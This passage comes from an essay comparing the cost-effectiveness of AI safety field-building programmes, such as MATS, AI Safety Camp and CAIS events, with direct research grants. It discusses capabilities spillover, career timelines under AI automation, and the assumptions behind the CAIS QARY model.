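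Scholl still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but he says recruiters make "low-information, high-leverage bets". A short conversation can redirect a career, but the recruiter knows little about the person and has almost no control over what follows. He also worries that the people who are easiest to persuade may be the most confused about which work would help. A funder paying for a research project at least knows what the researcher plans to do.

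MATS has much better numbers. Replying to Scholl, Kidd estimated that about 80% of alumni work on AI safety and about 2% work on capabilities at frontier AI companies. MATS's longer-run career data are less favorable, with eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. If 80% work on safety, that ratio implies that roughly 10% work on capabilities, most of them outside frontier companies.

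Sending one person into capabilities for every eight who join safety does no net harm as long as that person does less than eight times as much damage as the average safety recruit does good. The reply for MATS set a far more forgiving standard. It estimated that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though it allowed that the number might be nearer ten, because safety has far fewer people and each addition matters more. A supporter illustrated this with an invented field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each side, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. But if the danger depends more on how soon very powerful AI arrives than on this ratio, the extra 500 capabilities researchers do harm that the ratio doesn't measure.

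Critics also dispute who should count as working on safety. About 22% of all MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, a figure that would alarm Scholl if he ran the programme. Some safety work makes current models more reliable, and so easier to sell, without helping to control much more capable ones. Suppose half of the eight safety recruits do this kind of work. The programme then produces five people who speed AI up for every four who make it safer, and it does net harm if the average damage done by one of the five is more than 0.8 times the average good done by one of the four. This would still be acceptable by MATS's standard, but a critic who thinks a capabilities researcher does about as much damage as a safety researcher does good would want the programme to close.

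This affects the cost of field-building. In the earlier fellowship example, recruiting people was cheaper than employing an experienced researcher only if somebody else paid the recruits' salaries, and AI companies have the most money to do so. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* asked why scarce charitable money should help companies recruit when they can easily pay for it themselves. A funder who shares this worry has to count the cost of employing recruits outside those companies, which removes much of field-building's price advantage.

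Averages also miss rare, very large effects. One critic argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to interest people in the risks of AI, and that field-building has probably done great harm if those companies count against it. Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with the people who have worried publicly about these risks for years and whom others now turn to for advice. Another reply was that AI now attracts so much money and talent that a few extra recruits can hardly speed it up as much as the early ones did. This makes the history of those companies a weak guide to the effects of the next grant, although a programme that helped found another frontier company would be an exception.

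Funding research also carries risks. Lermen warns that interpretability methods could help AI systems understand and edit themselves, and so speed up their own improvement. But a research funder can at least check a proposal for such dangers before funding it.

### What newcomers can add as AI improves

In a comment on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), one reader guessed that half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research, because the systems will have moved further ahead by the time these people learn what today's researchers know. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already be cutting back on the earliest stages of recruitment.

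Bergal replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students, so most field-building looks good even if very little time is left. She made a partial exception for work with high-school students. The career stories she collected are mixed on how soon people do useful work. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material before helping to teach Redwood's course. Neel Nanda spent a year on three internships before joining Anthropic, and says his work in them had little or no direct impact, though they convinced him that the career was realistic.

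Even if Bergal is right that a recruit needs one year to become useful, the multiplier argument gets weaker as the time available shrinks. If AI takes over the research after 30 years, the recruit adds 29 years of work to the recruiter's 30, which is close to the doubling on which the argument rests. If AI takes over after two years, the recruit adds one year to the recruiter's two. That is still a good return on a few conversations, but a much poorer one on an expensive fellowship.

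Automation won't affect all newcomers equally. The people MATS Research interviewed expected demand to fall within two to five years for junior staff who mainly carry out other people's technical plans. The interviewees found that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that someone then has to rewrite. Automation was therefore raising the standard a newcomer had to meet.

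The same people expected strategic judgement, the ability to direct AI systems and research taste to matter more. Research taste means picking promising directions and setting priorities without constant guidance, and MATS Research considers it perhaps the most important and elusive skill to develop. A three-month fellowship discourages fellows from developing these skills, because their careers benefit most from having a result to show at the end. The rising coding scores at MATS also measure a skill that AI is taking over. Kidd expects mentors to start valuing strategic knowledge more as AI replaces some of the work of Iterators.

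Automation could weaken the case for some research grants too. If AI agents can run routine experiments on their own, a funder might do better to buy computing power for them than to pay a new fellow or a senior researcher for the same work. The case for human researchers is stronger where somebody has to decide which problem to work on. People often develop that judgement through the long apprenticeships that are hardest to expand.

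Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what is at stake, and from building tools that could help governments or companies coordinate. They thought very little comes from research, and that most current alignment work is useless, though they thought this was true of most work in any field. The first commenter replied that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, but agreed that the argument from automation applies much less to policy and communication.

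If research matters so little, the case for putting it first fails, and so does much of the case for technical fellowships. A funder would instead look for people who can explain AI to officials and the public, but they are also hard to train quickly. MATS Research heard that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know which agencies exist or how governments make policy, and can't learn enough of this from reading. Employers wanted people who had already worked in government.

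## What the cost-effectiveness estimates show

Few people have tried to put training and research on one numerical scale, and LTFF's managers rarely made explicit estimates even for single grants. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and runs courses and events, commissioned the most detailed attempt, a model of seven field-building programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four of them, and a companion analysis covers three events for professional researchers. CAIS ran several of the programmes. Its staff and some outside practitioners supplied the inputs, mostly quick guesses that the model's developers then adjusted for consistency.

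### One unit for both uses of money

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers. The scientist is at peak productivity and works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from causing errors in an AI model. Other work counts for more or less. For example, an hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour.

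The number of QARYs that one participant produces over a career is

Q = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

Here s is the weight for the person's role and a is their ability. The other factors can change with t, the number of years since the programme began:

- h is the share of a full working year that the person spends on research.
- r is the relevance of their topic, with adversarial robustness set at 1.
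- p is their productivity compared with its peak.
- d is the discount for research done later.
- k is the probability that they still work in AI.

The integral multiplies these five factors at each moment and adds up the results over 60 years. The model calculates Q with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants, and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

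In the developers' simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers. Without changing jobs, each moves 1% of their work from a topic irrelevant to safety to adversarial robustness, and keeps it there for 60 years. If every other factor equals 1, each researcher adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), so the programme yields 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The model assigns QARYs only to technical research, not to work by officials or lobbyists, so a funder can't use it to rate training for governance careers.

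### Field-building on both sides of direct funding

The table ranks the seven programmes alongside two hypothetical research grants, one paying a talented scientist for one year and the other paying a talented PhD student for five.

| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
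| Summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| *Research grant: PhD student* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Research grant: scientist* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
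| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Two of the programmes do worse than either research grant, four do better than both, and the student group falls between the two grants. The best and worst programmes differ by a factor of about 6,000, so on these numbers the choice of programme matters far more than whether it counts as field-building. The Atlas figure is probably the least fair, because the model excludes Atlas's aims other than technical safety research, and Atlas's organisers were too busy to check the inputs. The model's developers tried to compensate by making optimistic guesses.

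### Why the events do so well

Cost per participant explains most of the difference. The contest cost about $300 per participant, the workshop about $200 and the social about $15. The model's intermediate results imply that Atlas cost around $80,000 per student.

At such low prices, an event can look worthwhile even if it changes very little. The contest was about trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model and triggered by a particular input. CAIS gives this topic a relevance of 10. It assumes that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered already spent half their time on trojans and the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It also assumes that they then moved 2% of their research to trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. The assumed gain from the social is smaller, at about 0.05. The funded scientist, by contrast, moves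 from 0 to 10.

The model gives one professor the same weight as 100 engineers, which also raises the estimates for the social and the workshop because they attracted many professors. Adding the role weights more than doubled the estimate for the social but cut the estimate for the contest by over 60%, because many contest entrants were engineers. Anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes counts as a participant in the model.

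Dividing each event's result by the scientist's 170 shows how many times smaller the event's true effect would have to be than the model assumes for the two to be equal. The factor is about 2 for the contest, 19 for the workshop and 170 for the social. The social had roughly 310 attendees, so an average gain of 0.05 is equivalent to one or two of them switching completely from irrelevant work to trojans. One such switch per hundred socials would be enough to match the scientist per dollar. Inputs like these could easily be off by a factor of two, so the contest's lead means little, but an error large enough to account for the social's lead is much less likely.

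A reader who ran the code was surprised that a social could yield about half a QARY per attendee. The reader traced the gain to a single line and asked where its numbers came from. The developers had said they generally asked practitioners what participants worked on and how the event might have changed that. They admitted that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important input. The reader also noticed that the code divided the total gain among 400 attendees but simulated only about 312. Correcting this would raise the result by about 28%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the gain itself.

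The larger problem for a funder is that $1 million would pay for about 190 socials, which would soon be inviting the same people, so nobody could spend that much at this rate of return. The developers also modelled the workshop with $75,000 less prize money. That version would cost $35,000 and yield 250 QARYs, so the last $75,000 of the real workshop's budget bought only 110 more. That is about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, compared with about 7,000 per $1 million for the first $35,000. Even the lower figure is almost nine times the scientist's. But a funder with a large budget would quickly run out of these opportunities, and the developers suggest running several kinds of programme at once.

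Choosing a more relevant topic can matter as much as choosing between events and grants. The developers also modelled a contest on stopping AI systems from seeking power, a topic they gave a relevance of 100. They estimated that it would yield 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times as many as the trojan contest. A scientist working on the same topic would yield about 1,700, so the contest would still be more cost-effective, by a factor of about 6 instead of 58.

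### Doubts about the funded scientist

One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* doubted that a year's funding for one scientist could produce 84 QARYs. The model multiplies the scientist's year by 10 for ability relative to the average researcher and by 10 for the relevance of the topic, which gives 100 QARYs before small reductions for timing and productivity. The PhD student gets the same two weights but counts as a tenth of a scientist, works at about half their peak productivity, and does much of the work several years later. Oliver Zhang of CAIS, posting as oliver z, confirmed the two weights. He also defended valuing the average scientist at about ten times the average new PhD, because few PhDs become scientists and those who do collect far more citations.

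Another reader searched the published parameter files, found every ability setting equal to 1, and asked where the tenfold ability came from. Nobody answered in the discussion. The model gives most participants in field-building programmes roughly average ability. If it did the same for the funded scientist, a grant would yield 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170, and every programme except Atlas would yield more. The tenfold weight amounts to assuming that a funder can reliably pick out exceptional researchers in advance. An experienced grantmaker may be able to do this for someone with a long publication record, but it is a generous assumption for a PhD student.

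The model makes two other debatable assumptions about research grants. The first is that the scientist would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. Many applicants already work on safety and might find other money, so this assumption overstates the grant's value. The second is that the benefit ends when the funding stops, which excludes later safety work and the newcomers whom the scientist supervises. Leaving these out understates the grant's value, particularly if supervisors are scarce.

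### Research now or later

In the model, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today. A student entering the third year of university would take about eight years to finish a doctorate. A year of research done then is worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 of a year done today, so it would take about six such years to match one today.

The developers justify this rate by pointing out that new research areas often grow exponentially at first. A researcher who joins when there are three others can influence the area's direction much more than one who joins when there are 300. They also thought a 30% rate was plausible, especially for someone who expects powerful AI soon. At that rate, one year of research now would be worth about as much as 17 years of research done eight years from now.

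Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI models and better concepts than exist today. Someone who held that view strongly might value research 20% more with each year of delay. One research year now would then be worth only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. The value of a future researcher relative to a present one differs by a factor of about 26 between this view and the model's default.

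The discount rate barely affects the ranking of the three professional events, since they all influence research immediately. It matters more for comparisons between students and professionals. Discounting, along with smaller adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, cut the estimates for the events about 14-fold but the estimate for undergraduate stipends about 50-fold. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates, because some of its members are already PhD students, and ties for last at very low ones. If AI systems take over much of the research within a few years, the high rates apply, and programmes for high-school students look even less cost-effective than they did in 2023.

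### The cost of a new researcher at AI Safety Camp

Arb Research, a consultancy, examined the simpler question of how much it costs AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers work on team projects, to bring one more researcher into the field. The camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp, though Holton carried out the investigation independently.

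The Arb team tracked 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. Thirteen of them already had research experience in AI or a related field. The other eight, or 7.9% of all participants, had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed no careers among the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 1.6%.

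Holton settled on an estimate that 5–10% of participants become new researchers. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000–300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. At the higher budget, the cost is $30,000 with a 10% success rate and almost $190,000 with the 1.6% rate. The study had no comparison group, and the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight who joined the field might have done so without the camp.

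When a commenter pointed Holton to the CAIS model, he made a quick conversion. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten QARYs, the camp yields 333 QARYs per $1 million. The closest figure in the model is 340, for the undergraduate stipends. Holton thought his result was similar to the figure for the summer course, but that figure is 19.

Joel Becker, another commenter, thought the estimate of 333 was much too high. The CAIS model counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and at a 20% annual discount rate even an endless career is worth only five years of research done now. Holton then assumed that half of the recruits become scientists, ignored the rest, and discounted ten years of work to 4.5, which lowered the estimate to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before recruits start work would halve that figure.

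A first-year university student considering a career in AI safety made a lower estimate in 2026. The student assumed they would graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrived and ended the useful part of a research career. They put a new researcher's output at 30% of the field's average for the first two years and 70% after that. The 30% comes from a study of Norwegian academics, in which the less productive half produced about 15% of the output. This gives 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years. Replacing Holton's ten years with 1.7 gives about 57 quality-adjusted years per $1 million.

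The student did not adjust these years for role, topic or delay, so they are not QARYs, and the 57 can't be compared with the CAIS scientist's 170. Holton's 75 is also hard to compare with the 170, because his conversion gives recruits average ability and a relevance of 1, while the scientist gets 10 for each.

Measuring a research grant in ordinary research years makes the comparison fairer. Holton and Yagudin calculated from LTFF's records that funding a researcher for a year cost about $80,000, which is 12.5 research years per $1 million. If LTFF's grantees were about average for the field, the camp's 57 research years per $1 million is more than four times as many. But at the 1.6% success rate, the camp's figure falls to 9, which is lower than the figure for grants.

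The grants are also more cost-effective if the funder has to pay the recruits. A recruit who costs $30,000 to find and $80,000 a year to employ for 3.6 years costs $318,000 in total, so $1 million buys only about 5 quality-adjusted years. Holton guessed that producing new researchers was the better use of money overall, except perhaps for a funder that was short of money and had to support its own recruits.

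### Evidence since 2023

The CAIS estimates are now mainly of historical interest. CAIS had already discontinued the summer course when the model came out, and the relevance weights reflect CAIS's opinions at that time. No later model, and no published trial, seems to have compared training with research grants on a single scale. The student's 2026 calculation went on to compare a safety career with donations to global health charities, which doesn't help someone choosing between a fellowship and a research grant.

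MATS's costs allow a rough comparison with research grants. It put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800, about what LTFF paid for half a year of a researcher's time. To match a grant, a place on the fellowship would therefore have to add about half a year of comparable research, or more if the fellow's later salary is counted. Commenting on Arb's assessment, Kidd objected to such comparisons because newcomers need mentors as well as money. He said that MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, and he expected its money to do much less good if it all went to independent researchers through LTFF. His expectation is the most direct comparison anyone has offered, but it is only his judgement.

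The data on how much MATS speeds people up are weak. *Where do MATS alumni go?* uses a late-2025 survey in which 123 alumni described their current work and what they thought MATS had done for them. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The CAIS model's developers recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. MATS could use applicants it narrowly rejected as the control group. Someone would still have to judge the quality of the research, which Holton and Yagudin found too difficult to attempt.
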